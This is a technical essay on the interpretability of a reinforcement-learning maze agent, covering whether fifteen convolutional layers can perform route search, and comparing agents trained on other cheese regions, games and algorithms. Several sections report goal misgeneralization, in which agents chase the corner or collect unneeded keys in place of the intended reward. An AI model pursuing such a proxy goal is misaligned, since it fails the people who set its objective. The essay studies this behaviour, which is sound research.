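The network's last layer might look much the same whether it planned a route or used a collection of heuristics. We would expect heuristics to reach a decision by adding up pushes, and a planner would also have to convert its plan into a push for one action. The two would differ in how channel 121 gets its value.

In the one-wall pair, the channel's sum changes from 36.7 to 1.9 although the cheese does not move, so the convolutions must combine the cheese's location with the layout of the walls. A detector for blocked corridors could explain the change if the wall is right next to the mouse. If the wall is far away, the convolutions have to carry its effect through the maze to the mouse, which amounts to computing some route, though not necessarily comparing alternatives.

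Nobody seems to have worked out what the seven convolutions between the cheese-tracking channels and Betley's channels compute. Mini and colleagues could not explain how the later layers use the cheese-tracking channels, and Betley, who started from the other end, did not trace his channels back.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the most direct later attempt to look for a route computation. They examined a network from the same set of experiments by Langosco and colleagues, grouped the positions in a layer by their activations across all channels, and compared a coloured map of the groups with the maze. After the first convolution, the groups corresponded to corners, straight passages, the mouse and the cheese. After the second, the mouse's group seemed to be spreading into the corridors, with one version of the group going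 right and another going up. They suspected this was the beginning of a flood fill, an algorithm that spreads a label from one square to every square connected to it. If the label records the mouse's first step, the label that reaches the cheese gives the first step of a route there.

This idea is attractive but has little support. After two convolutions, the mouse can affect only the activations close to it, so ordinary blurring might look like the start of a flood fill. Trim and Grayston call the groups fuzzy. A flood fill from the mouse would also leave the answer at the cheese, but Betley found the high values around the mouse, so the network would have to carry the answer back. A signal that spread from the cheese to the mouse would fit his observation more directly. Halfway through the network, at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, Trim and Grayston's method no longer produced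 groups they could interpret. They suggested that the network might by then have removed short dead ends from its representation of the maze, but they did not test this.

They found that when the mouse could either go up or take a step left that brought it closer to its goal, it went left with a probability of 96%, so the attraction to the corner isn't simply a habit of going up. They tested this in only one maze, but the result agrees with Betley's finding that the "up" channel depends on where the branches lead.

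*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a September 2024 post, examines how an agent selects its target. It reports that in its agent, the closeness of the cheese has the most influence in the later layers, especially in the dense layer before the value head. This suggests where to look for the effect of context, but it doesn't explain how an agent finds its way around the walls.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examined the key-collecting agent's network layer by layer using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the activations. In the second convolutional layer tested, the probes identified the current target 96.6% of the time but the direction of movement only 42.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. Accuracy for direction rose unevenly in later layers, reaching 63.6% in one convolutional layer, falling to 51.7%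 in the next, and peaking at 67.3% in the second dense layer. Still, the general order, target first and direction later, matches what researchers have found at the two ends of the gap in the maze network.

Probes on the seven unexplained convolutions could show where the direction first becomes readable, but finding out how the network computes it would require following the weights from one layer to the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) did this for a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, and *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* infers a maze-solving network's method from how its output changes step by step. The cheese-seeking network has no repeated steps, but a researcher could use Betley's pairs in a similar way, by moving the altered wall further and further from the mouse and recording in which layer the difference first reaches the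 mouse's part of the grid and at what distance channel 121 stops responding correctly.

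## How much search fifteen convolutional layers could carry out

When Turner's team published its first results, a reader asked whether a larger network or a different design could learn a search algorithm such as A*. Turner thought not, unless the architecture changed considerably, because search is "very awkward to represent in deep conv nets". If he is right, the failure to find search inside the maze network is weak evidence about what training tends to produce, because this network was unlikely to learn search in the first place. The mouse's successes would then be more interesting, because the network would have guided it to a distant place in an unfamiliar maze without any search.

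Whether he is right depends on the kind of search. The network's layout is simple enough that one can calculate by hand how far a signal can travel inside it and how many steps of a maze-solving method would fit into one forward pass.

### How far a signal can travel

Each activation depends on a limited window of the picture, its receptive field. Suppose that this window is $r$ pixels wide, that neighbouring positions are $j$ pixels apart, and that the next layer combines $k$ positions side by side and moves $s$ positions between one output and the next. After that layer, the window and the spacing are

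$$r'=r+(k-1)\,j,\qquad j'=s\,j$$

Every convolution has $k=3$ and $s=1$, and every pooling step has $k=3$ and $s=2$. The first convolution widens the window from 1 pixel to 3, and pooling widens it to 5. Adjacent positions are then 2 pixels apart, so each convolution before the next pooling step adds 4 pixels. The last column of the table gives the distance from the window's centre to its edge in maze squares, which are 2.56 pixels wide.

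| After | Grid | Convolutions so far | Window (pixels) | Reach to each side (squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, convolution and pooling | 32×32 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Block 1, both residual blocks | 32×32 | 5 | 21 | 3.9 |
| Block 2, convolution and pooling | 16×16 | 6 | 29 | 5.5 |
| Block 2, first residual block (cheese-tracking channels) | 16×16 | 8 | 45 | 8.6 |
| Block 2, second residual block | 16×16 | 10 | 61 | 11.7 |
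| Block 3, convolution and pooling | 8×8 | 11 | 77 | 14.8 |
| Block 3, first residual block | 8×8 | 13 | 109 | 21.1 |
| Block 3, second residual block | 8×8 | 15 | 141 | 27.3 |

The kernel sizes come from two public versions of the design, duo-ai's *Source code for duo_ai.models.impala* and OpenAI's *models.py*, which agree. Neither is the maze network's own code, but with four times duo-ai's default number of channels, the design has 128 channels in the correct layer and about 3.65 million parameters, close to the 3.5 million that Mini and colleagues report.

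At the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, the window is 45 pixels wide, out of the picture's 64, or between 17 and 18 squares. This is an upper limit. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only a 10×10 block of activations, which is about 16 squares wide, probably because pooling discards faint changes at the edge of the window. By the end of the third block, the window is more than twice as wide as the picture, so every activation can depend on every pixel.

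The reach to each side matters more for route-finding. In a 25×25 maze, a mouse on its starting square and cheese in the top-right corner are 24 squares apart both horizontally and vertically. The cheese can't affect activations at the mouse's position until the last residual block, and then only through a signal that travels almost straight along the diagonal, ignoring the walls. A signal that followed a winding corridor would need more layers than the network has. The direction channels that Betley found are active around the mouse, so at this distance their values can't come from a signal that followed such a corridor all the way from the cheese.

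After the second convolution, where Trim and Grayston thought they saw a flood fill beginning, the mouse can have affected activations at most 4 pixels away, or about one and a half squares. They also suggested that the network has removed short dead ends by the middle layers. This is at least possible, since a reach of 8.6 squares is enough to do so.

### Two ways to solve a small maze

The following maze has 7×7 squares. M is the mouse, C is the cheese, # is wall and a dot is open corridor.

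```
. # . . . . C
. # . # # # #
. # . . . . .
. # . # # # #
. . . # . . .
. # . # # # .
M # . . . . .
```

Breadth-first search can start from the cheese. In each sweep over the maze, it marks every unmarked open square next to a marked one and gives it the number of that sweep. The mouse is 12 steps from the cheese, so the marks reach it in the twelfth sweep. From any square, the mouse can then follow a shortest path by moving to the neighbour with the lowest number. At the first fork, two squares above M, the square to the right is numbered 9 and the one above is numbered 11, so the mouse should go right.

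Dead-end filling instead removes the squares that can't be on the route. In each sweep, it turns every open square with only one open neighbour into wall, except the squares with the mouse and the cheese. All the dead ends shrink at the same time. The one on the left and the one two rows below the cheese are each four squares long and disappear after four sweeps. The long one at the bottom takes ten sweeps, after which only the route is left.

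The network only has to choose the next move, so it doesn't need the whole route. At the first fork, dead-end filling closes every exit except the correct one in four sweeps, while breadth-first search takes nine sweeps to bring a mark beside the mouse. At the second fork, two squares further right, filling takes ten sweeps because of the long dead end, and breadth-first search takes seven. In general, breadth-first search is quick when the correct branch is short, and dead-end filling is quick when all the wrong branches are short.

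A convolution can carry out either kind of sweep. For breadth-first search, let $m$ be 1 on marked squares and 0 elsewhere, let $w$ be 1 on walls and 0 elsewhere, and let $S$ be the sum of $m$ over a square and its four neighbours. The new marks are

$$m'=\mathrm{ReLU}(S-5w)-\mathrm{ReLU}(S-5w-1)$$

where ReLU, which the network already applies between its convolutions, replaces negative numbers with zero. On a wall, $S-5w$ is never above zero, so the square stays unmarked. On an open square, the result is 1 if there is a mark on it or next to it, and 0 otherwise. The next convolution can do the subtraction as part of its own weighted sum, so each sweep takes one layer. Dead-end filling needs a similar formula that counts open neighbours.

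A convolutional network can therefore carry out a single step of search without much difficulty, but repeating the step is harder. The maze network has different weights in each layer, so it would have to learn the step separately for each repetition, on grids that become coarser and never line up exactly with the squares of the maze. The first layers also have to recognise the walls, the mouse and the cheese from their colours.

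Breadth-first search meets the definition of internal search because the mouse moves to the neighbouring square with the best score. Dead-end filling is harder to classify because it assigns no scores and only rules out squares until one exit remains.

### Fifteen layers against 169 rooms

The grid that Betley noticed divides a 25×25 maze into 169 rooms, each two steps from the next. A route from the bottom-left room to the top-right one takes at least 24 moves between rooms, or 48 steps. The longest possible route winds back and forth through every room and takes 168 moves, or 336 steps.

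The last convolution reaches 27 squares, enough for about 13 moves between rooms along a straight corridor. A wave starting from the cheese can therefore travel at most about halfway to the starting square, even by the shortest route, unless it moves diagonally around corners. Waves from both the mouse and the cheese would roughly double the distance, if the network could detect where they met. One reader who guessed at the network's method before the results came out had a similar scheme in mind. The limit hardly matters in small mazes. A 5×5 maze has nine rooms, so no route in it has more than eight moves.

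Some large mazes are also easy for one of the two methods. With the mouse at one end of the snake and the cheese at the other, breadth-first search needs 168 sweeps, even at one room per sweep, but dead-end filling needs none because there are no dead ends. If the cheese is in the next room and the other exit leads into a dead end that winds through the rest of the maze, breadth-first search from the cheese reaches the mouse almost at once, while dead-end filling needs more than 150 sweeps. A network that used both methods would get the next move right whenever either the correct branch or all the wrong ones were short enough.

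Both methods fail if the mouse is in the middle of the snake and the cheese is at one end. There are then 84 rooms in each direction, far too many for fifteen layers. If the mouse had walked there from the other end, it could reach the cheese by continuing the same way, but it has no memory of where it came from.

Another reader's guess is that the network computes a route in parallel without repeated sweeps, by working out which openings of each small patch connect and then merging the patches. This needs few rounds, because patches of 2×2 rooms merge into patches of 4×4, then 8×8, then 16×16, which is already larger than the maze. But the network has to record much more about each patch as the patches grow. A 2×2 patch can have eight openings on its edge, which form 28 pairs, and the network must record whether each pair connects inside the patch. A 4×4 patch has up to 120 such pairs, and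 an 8×8 patch up to 496. A route can also cross the seam between two patches several times, so a merge may itself take several steps. The network's 128 channels have room for many of these facts, and its depth alone doesn't rule the method out, but training would have to find a complicated scheme.

A* and similar algorithms would be harder to fit into fifteen layers. They pick one square at a time from candidates all over the maze, and each choice depends on the results of the last one. A convolution can't compare distant squares, and even at one choice per layer, fifteen choices would cover only a small part of the 169 rooms. Adding channels wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the number of successive layers.

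Where none of the parallel methods is enough, the network needs shortcuts, such as a preference for corridors that lead up and right, which would often have been correct in training. The dense layer, which contains about 2.1 million of the network's parameters, is a natural place for such rules because it has separate weights for each position.

The network also runs again at every step, and the remaining problem usually shrinks as the mouse gets closer to its destination. This helps less after a wrong turn. A mouse that enters a long dead end may turn back once the end comes within range, but back at the fork, the network receives the same image as before and favours the same wrong branch. Only the randomness in the mouse's moves can then get it out. In a vector field, such a trap would appear as two arrows pointing at each other in a corridor with no cheese. The place in the seed 0 maze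 where the mouse settles far below the corner might be such a trap, though nobody seems to have checked.

### Networks that repeat a step

If the obstacle is repetition, an obvious remedy is to use the same layer many times. In 2016, Aviv Tamar and colleagues did this with value iteration networks, which contain a built-in planning module. The module starts with a value $V_0$ of zero for every square $x$ and repeatedly computes

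$$V_{n+1}(x)=\max_a\bigl[R(x,a)+\gamma V_n(x_a)\bigr]$$

where $R(x,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ on that square, $x_a$ is the square it leads to and $\gamma$ is a discount. In the small maze above, with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and a discount of 0.9, the square to the right of the first fork ends up with a value of 0.43 and the one above it with 0.35. This is a breadth-first wave with discounted values in place of sweep numbers. The module learns its rewards and the effects of actions from data, but the designers supplied the search, so such networks don't show that training would discover one.

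Later researchers let networks learn the step itself. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) compared recurrent networks, which reuse one block of layers, with fixed-depth networks that had the same layout but separate weights for each block. After training to draw the route through 9×9 mazes (25 rooms), both kinds solved more than 97% of new mazes of that size. The researchers then tested them on 13×13 mazes (49 rooms), counting an answer as correct only if it matched the whole route. With 20 layers, the recurrent networks solved 12.7% and the fixed-depth networks 7.9%. With 44 layers, they solved 29.7% and 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes. With five more repetitions, which a fixed-depth network has no way to run, they solved over 70% without retraining.

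These figures show that a fixed-depth network can be nearly perfect on the mazes it trained for without a method that extends to larger ones. Success in training mazes is therefore poor evidence that the mouse relies on a general route computation. The figures don't imply that the maze network should fail in large mazes, because its training included every size up to 25×25 and it only has to choose one move at a time.

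The recurrent solvers have been easier to interpret, and what they learned looks more like dead-end filling than breadth-first search. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examined a solver that Arpit Bansal and colleagues had trained on 9×9 mazes in 2022. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved every test maze, up to 99×99 squares. Knutson and colleagues then added loops to the mazes. Dead-end filling can't remove a loop, because every square on it has at least two open neighbours, and the network left the loops in its answers too. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where the answer was wrong.

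The network behaved like dead-end filling only when the route started at a dead end, as it always did in the training mazes. When Knutson and colleagues let the route start elsewhere, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling solves all of those mazes. When they trained new networks on mazes with loops, overall accuracy rose sharply, but the networks became worse at extending to larger mazes, and their answers no longer resembled those of any algorithm the researchers could identify.

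*NeuralSolver* (2024) describes a similar pattern in another recurrent solver. In visualizations of its internal state, the changes seem to start at the dead ends, in parallel, and finish near the player. Like the comparison of outputs, this is indirect evidence about the method. Still, a convolutional network could plausibly learn dead-end filling, since whether to fill a square depends only on its immediate neighbours.

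Unlike the maze network, these solvers reuse their layers and learned from pictures of the correct route instead of from rewards. The key-collecting agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is closer to the maze network in both respects. It has only five convolutional layers, yet it mastered its game, with an average reward of 9.99. In one channel, strongly negative activations follow the corridors that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero around each object once the agent has collected it. When the researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze, the agent went to the fourth arm every time, although all the paths were still open.

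Dead-end filling also produces a map of the corridors worth visiting. But a network could produce such a map in other ways, and the study doesn't report whether the map leaves out dead-end side branches. The result does show that a few convolutions can produce a pattern that follows the corridors and guides the agent's movements.

### Searches that would fit

Turner's remark holds for search that examines one candidate after another. The maze network could do this for a handful of candidates at most, such as the exits of a fork, and it could not explore a large maze that way. The remark doesn't hold for search that spreads through the maze in parallel. The architecture leaves room for a wave of about 13 rooms from the cheese, for the removal of dead ends of similar length, and perhaps for some merging of patches. (Signs of planning in networks that play Sokoban or chess don't settle which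 of these, if any, the maze network uses.)

An experiment that looked for such a computation therefore might or might not find one. Mini and colleagues don't report testing how the network finds its routes, and their results from mazes in which they lengthened the path to the cheese can't distinguish route-finding from target selection.

Mazes with the cheese inside the top-right block would avoid this problem if one branch of a distant fork led to both the cheese and the corner and the other was a dead end. A researcher could then lengthen only the dead end, far from the fork, and record the mouse's first move. The change should not affect a network that relies on a wave from the cheese. A network that fills dead ends should start to make mistakes once the branch is too long for its remaining layers, somewhere below 13 rooms. If the network uses simple rules about corridors, its mistakes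 should depend on the first few squares of each branch, regardless of the branch's length.

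## Agents trained on other cheese regions, tasks and algorithms

Nearly everything researchers know about the mouse comes from one trained network. Training with a different cheese region, game or algorithm might have produced an agent that behaves differently. The closest comparison is with networks trained on the same maze task but with other cheese regions.

### The other cheese regions

Langosco and colleagues trained each network with the cheese in the top-right $n\times n$ block, then tested it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The maze network is the one with $n=5$. Networks trained with larger regions reached the cheese more often, but they still used location as a guide "until the region is quite large".

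The success rates appear in a plot, without a table of values. Part of the rise does not reflect generalization, because a larger training region also makes the test mazes more like the training mazes. Suppose the twelve odd maze sizes from 3×3 to 25×25 are equally common and the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in the maze. The cheese would be inside the 5×5 region in about 30% of the test mazes and inside the 15×15 region in about 81%. A mouse that always reached cheese inside its training region, and never reached it elsewhere, would therefore still improve from about 30% to about 81%.

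Mini and colleagues repeated their three-distance regression for the networks from $n=3$ to $n=15$, with about 550 mazes for each. They left out the first two networks, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block.

| Region in training | Decision square to cheese, path | Decision square to cheese, straight-line | Cheese to top-right square, straight-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
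| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
| 14×14 | −0.743 | +0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

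In all thirteen networks, the mouse reaches the cheese less often when the cheese is further from the corner or the path to it is longer. The effect of the straight-line distance to the cheese is less consistent. It disappears for $n=3$, 11 and 12, reverses for $n=14$ and is tiny for $n=10$ and 13. It is strongest for $n=5$, the network where the team first noticed it.

A zero in this column doesn't prove that straight-line distance has no influence, because when two variables are nearly the same, the penalty on large coefficients tends to keep one and drop the other. The split between them can be arbitrary. For the maze network, the path and straight-line coefficients were −0.577 and −0.516 in the regression on 5,239 mazes and are −0.348 and −0.745 here, but they add up to −1.093 both times. The two regressions therefore give the same estimate of how much closeness to the cheese matters,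 but they hardly separate the effects of the two distances.

The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner doesn't shrink as the region grows, which is odd if the mouse merely learned where cheese tends to be. Network 15 was trained with cheese all over most mazes, yet its coefficient is larger than the maze network's. But a mouse that seldom misses the cheese can still have a large coefficient, and the published table includes neither the constants nor the success rates. Each size also has only one network, so chance in training may explain some of the variation between rows.

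### Too weak, or trained too narrowly

A commenter on the team's April 2023 statistical follow-up doubted anyone could learn much about more capable agents from this mouse. The commenter thought the network was too weak, and that a network able to learn an explicit path-finding algorithm would get the cheese more often, perhaps after a sudden jump in performance. People could then predict it best by assuming it was simply trying to reach the cheese. The commenter expected this to become true of AI systems in general at or below human-level ability. Turner thought that was wrong and offered to bet.

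Turner replied that the network had spare capacity. Langosco's team had also trained a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer, which still learned to reach the cheese every time. If the two versions are otherwise identical, the narrow one has about 0.6 million parameters, a sixth as many as the full version. Ulisse Mini had retrained networks with the original design and found that they behaved similarly.

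This is good evidence that the network is large enough for its training task, and the retrained copies make a fluke unlikely. It doesn't answer the point about path-finding, because removing channels leaves the number of layers unchanged, and the number of layers limits how far a search can get. Turner also didn't mention where the narrow network goes when the cheese moves.

Another participant suggested that the simplicity of the training task was more to blame than the size of the network. In response, the commenter also predicted that a slight change to the training would produce a pure cheese-finder. For example, one could add mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, or scatter 25 possible cheese squares over the whole maze instead of packing them into one block. The commenter considered the mouse's mixed behaviour an artefact of narrow training that would disappear once the mouse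 nearly always found the cheese.

Turner disagreed about how much effect many slight changes would have, citing the 15×15 network, which still sometimes goes to the corner even though its cheese region covers the whole maze at many maze sizes. He largely agreed about scattered cheese, and thought that scattering the 25 squares had a good chance of producing a mouse drawn to cheese more or less everywhere.

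The commenter guessed that the 15×15 network would reach the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner posted Langosco's plot and answered, "Nice prediction!" He had found a few videos in which that mouse missed the cheese, and he thought he remembered it going up and to the right. These misses show that the old habit can survive broad training, but a mouse that reaches the cheese more than 95% of the time is also close to what the commenter had in mind.

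The commenter proposed a better test, which nobody seems to have run. It would train a mouse with cheese in two 4×4 blocks, one at the top right and one at the bottom right, and compare it with the network trained on a single 6×6 block. The two blocks contain fewer squares (32 against 36), so if the mouse trained on them did better, as the commenter expected, that would mean the spread of the cheese locations matters more than their number. Turner guessed that when this mouse missed the cheese, it would go far to the right and end up either high or low.

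### The DreamerV3 wager

The commenter also suggested trying a stronger learning algorithm, DreamerV3, on the same task. It trains a world model, which is a network that predicts how the game will continue, and a policy that uses the world model's internal state to choose actions. The commenter offered to bet at even odds that a medium or extra-large version would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance of more than 99%. For comparison, the first blog post reported 69% for the maze network.

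Turner expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but still to produce a mouse that sometimes misses the cheese. He would be "somewhat surprised" by a success rate above 90% and "very surprised" by one above 99%. His forecast was closer to the commenter's than their argument suggests, since the commenter thought a rate below 90% was as likely as not.

The commenter offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment, and the code for both the algorithm and the maze is public. Nobody seems to have published a result.

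A high score would be hard to interpret. DreamerV3's world model is recurrent, so the mouse would have a memory and could back out of a dead end and try the other branch. It might reach the cheese more often because it navigates better, even if its goals were the same mixture of attractions as before. Even a perfect score wouldn't demonstrate internal search. DreamerV3 has no built-in tree search while it plays, as the commenter acknowledged, so researchers would still have to look inside the trained networks to find out whether they search.

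### A few mazes that separate cheese from corner

Experiments in CoinRun, another Procgen game, give better evidence on whether a slight change in training is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

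In mazes, randomizing the goal's position in 2% of training levels may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze game called Cheese in the Corner. Each square of the 13×13 grid has a 25% chance of being a wall, and the mouse can start anywhere. The cheese is in the top-left corner in most training mazes and in a random place in a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The network is again a feedforward IMPALA design, trained with PPO for 200 million steps.

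With ordinary training on this fixed mixture, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless $\alpha$ was around 10%. The reason is that ignoring the cheese costs little when the cheese is nearly always in the corner. If it is elsewhere in one maze out of 100, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the achievable reward. The paper proves that when $\alpha$ is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy with the wrong goal counts as good enough. (The proof shows that such a policy exists, and not that training will find it.)

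The alternative is to train on the mazes where the mouse does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a maze $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the reward is 1 and the discount is 0.999 per step, the best mouse earns 0.98. One that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.98. With the cheese in the corner, the same mouse has no regret at all. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the mixture of mazes $\Lambda$ with the highest average regret, and the policy tries to minimize it:

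$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the mouse's average shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. The simpler one stores the 4,096 mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. The other also makes altered copies of stored mazes by changing the walls or the starting square. They tested each with two estimates of regret, one based on the best result the mouse had achieved in that maze and one based on the shortest path, which a designer usually wouldn't know. All four combinations produced a mouse that went to the cheese when $\alpha$ was 1%.

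The strongest combination, altered copies with the true shortest path, worked at every positive $\alpha$ tested, down to one maze in 100,000. A run with the published settings draws about 1.6 million new mazes, so at that lowest rate only about 16 would have had the cheese in a random place. The alterations never moved the cheese, so the mouse apparently learned to pursue cheese throughout the grid from about 16 positions. This resembles the commenter's proposal of 25 scattered squares, except that the adversary repeated those mazes far more often than random sampling would have.

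Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. A small amount of variety can be enough, but with ordinary training the mouse still went to the corner when 1% of mazes were varied. The threshold also depends on the task, since ordinary training worked at 1% in a second game where a dish usually accompanies the cheese. Longer training on that game helped a little at 0.1%, but even after 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training did not match most regret-based methods at lower fractions.

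The regret-based methods weren't perfect either. In one wall layout, the researchers put the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn and found cheese positions where some of the trained mice did badly. In a third game, with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best possible score were biased.

Cheese in the Corner is closest to Langosco's $n=1$ network because its usual cheese position is a single square, whereas the maze network's training included plenty of cheese a few squares from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried something similar to the maze network's training by restricting the varied cheese to a block around the corner. Ordinary training did badly for every block size, while the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. The researchers measured only behaviour, so nobody knows whether a mouse trained this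 way has lost its attraction to the corner or just has a stronger attraction to cheese.

### Keys, chests and a wall the agent can walk through

Agents in other games also keep pursuing whatever used to lead to reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest uses up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

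Their CoinRun agent provides some evidence about search. The researchers replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The value head's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An agent that chose its moves by comparing these estimates should have stopped there or come back. The actual agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got that far. At least in this network, the policy doesn't maximize the network's estimate of future reward. It could still search using some other objective that the value head doesn't estimate.

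In 2026, a master's student at the University of Cape Town used the key-collecting agent to make the most detailed comparison with the mouse. In training, locks forced this agent to collect the blue key first, then the green and the red, and finally the gem. The student then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first in 93% of runs.

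The agent's target normally changes as it collects objects, while the mouse's depends on distances in the maze. Both targets therefore depend on context, and both agents tend to pursue a target that made sense in training even when a more direct route to the reward is open.

Retargeting was easy in this agent too. When the student added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key in 94% of runs. Activations also rise as the agent collects objects in a normal game. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. So raising all the activations may put the network in roughly the state it reaches after collecting the blue key.

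That explanation doesn't account for why subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key in 52% of runs, and the student wasn't sure of the reason. In the second convolutional layer, adding just 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75% of runs, so whether adding or subtracting leads to a given key depends on the layer. The student had to find the values by trial and error, and noted that such edits can put the network into states it never reaches in normal play.

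The two agents seem to differ most in how they represent their targets. Mini's team found eleven channels that track the cheese. The student looked for channels specific to each object. He or she placed the blue key, green key, red key and gem in turn at the end of the same corridor and had the agent take the same steps each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. Their activations rose and fell together along the route, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

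Such channels might be mixtures of separate signals. To check, the student trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. If the agent had a separate signal for each object, the autoencoders should have separated them. Instead, the objects shared features just as they had shared channels, and single features could redirect the agent to several objects depending on their strength.

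The key-collecting agent may differ less from the mouse than it seems to. The mouse's maze contains only one kind of object, so a channel that marks cheese might actually mark anything worth collecting. The key-collecting agent also has dedicated detectors in its first convolutional layer, including five channels that each identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy. It has only five convolutional layers, with 32 channels in the layer the student edited most, so it may share channels partly because it has fewer of them. The student cautioned that a full-size network might solve the same game differently.

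Most of these results come from a single saved version of the agent. The pattern of negative activations that marks where the agent still has to go also appears in versions from other points in training, but in different channels. Channel numbers are probably just as arbitrary in the mouse. Turner expected that a mouse trained with DreamerV3 could be steered through different channels, because there was "no grand reason" why channel 55 tracked the cheese.

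## What evidence of planning looks like in other networks

Researchers have found good evidence that networks trained to play Sokoban and chess work out some moves ahead of time. Nobody seems to have run the same experiments on the maze network. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan from search. A plan is any sequence of future actions, so a network could contain one without having searched for it, for instance because it has learned which sequence usually works in that kind of position.

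### Extra time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. A mouse that takes a wrong turn in a maze can walk back, so planning ahead matters more in Sokoban.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a Sokoban agent by reinforcement learning without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. Its network has three convolutional layers with memory, which run three times before every move. The agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for a large convolutional network without memory.

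"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" judges planning by behaviour, and one of its criteria is that a planner should benefit from extra time. In the test, the agent had to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels. The network kept processing the unchanged board, and the agent then solved about 5% more levels. The extra steps didn't help another recurrent network that had no convolutional layout.

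Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. Much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding hasty moves. In levels where a badly placed first box can block the rest, the agent normally pushed that box about four steps too early, and waiting prevented the mistake. The agent also sometimes walks in circles before pushing anything, and during these loops the plan the researchers decoded from its activations changed 60% faster than at other times.

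The gain from waiting means that repeated processing improves the agent's choices, but researchers had to examine the network's internals to learn much about what it computes while the agent waits.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to read two facts about every square from an agent with the same design: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers could record them only after each level ended.

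Linear probes trained on a 3×3 patch of middle-layer activations around each square scored about 0.93 for each direction of push. The score is F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Probes given the same patch of the raw board scored only about 0.41. The comparison with the raw board matters because a probe might work out the route itself from the positions of walls and boxes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against the same problem with a decoder that must predict all the steps of a plan at once, so it can't use its own earlier guesses to construct a plausible route.

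Even a fair probe can't establish planning on its own. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs even though the model has no need to plan. Evidence of planning must also show that the decoded information influences what the network does.

Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan. A probe learns a vector $w_k$ for each answer $k$, such as "down" or "never". To write that answer onto the square at $(x,y)$, they added the vector to the activations $g_{x,y}$ there:

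$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

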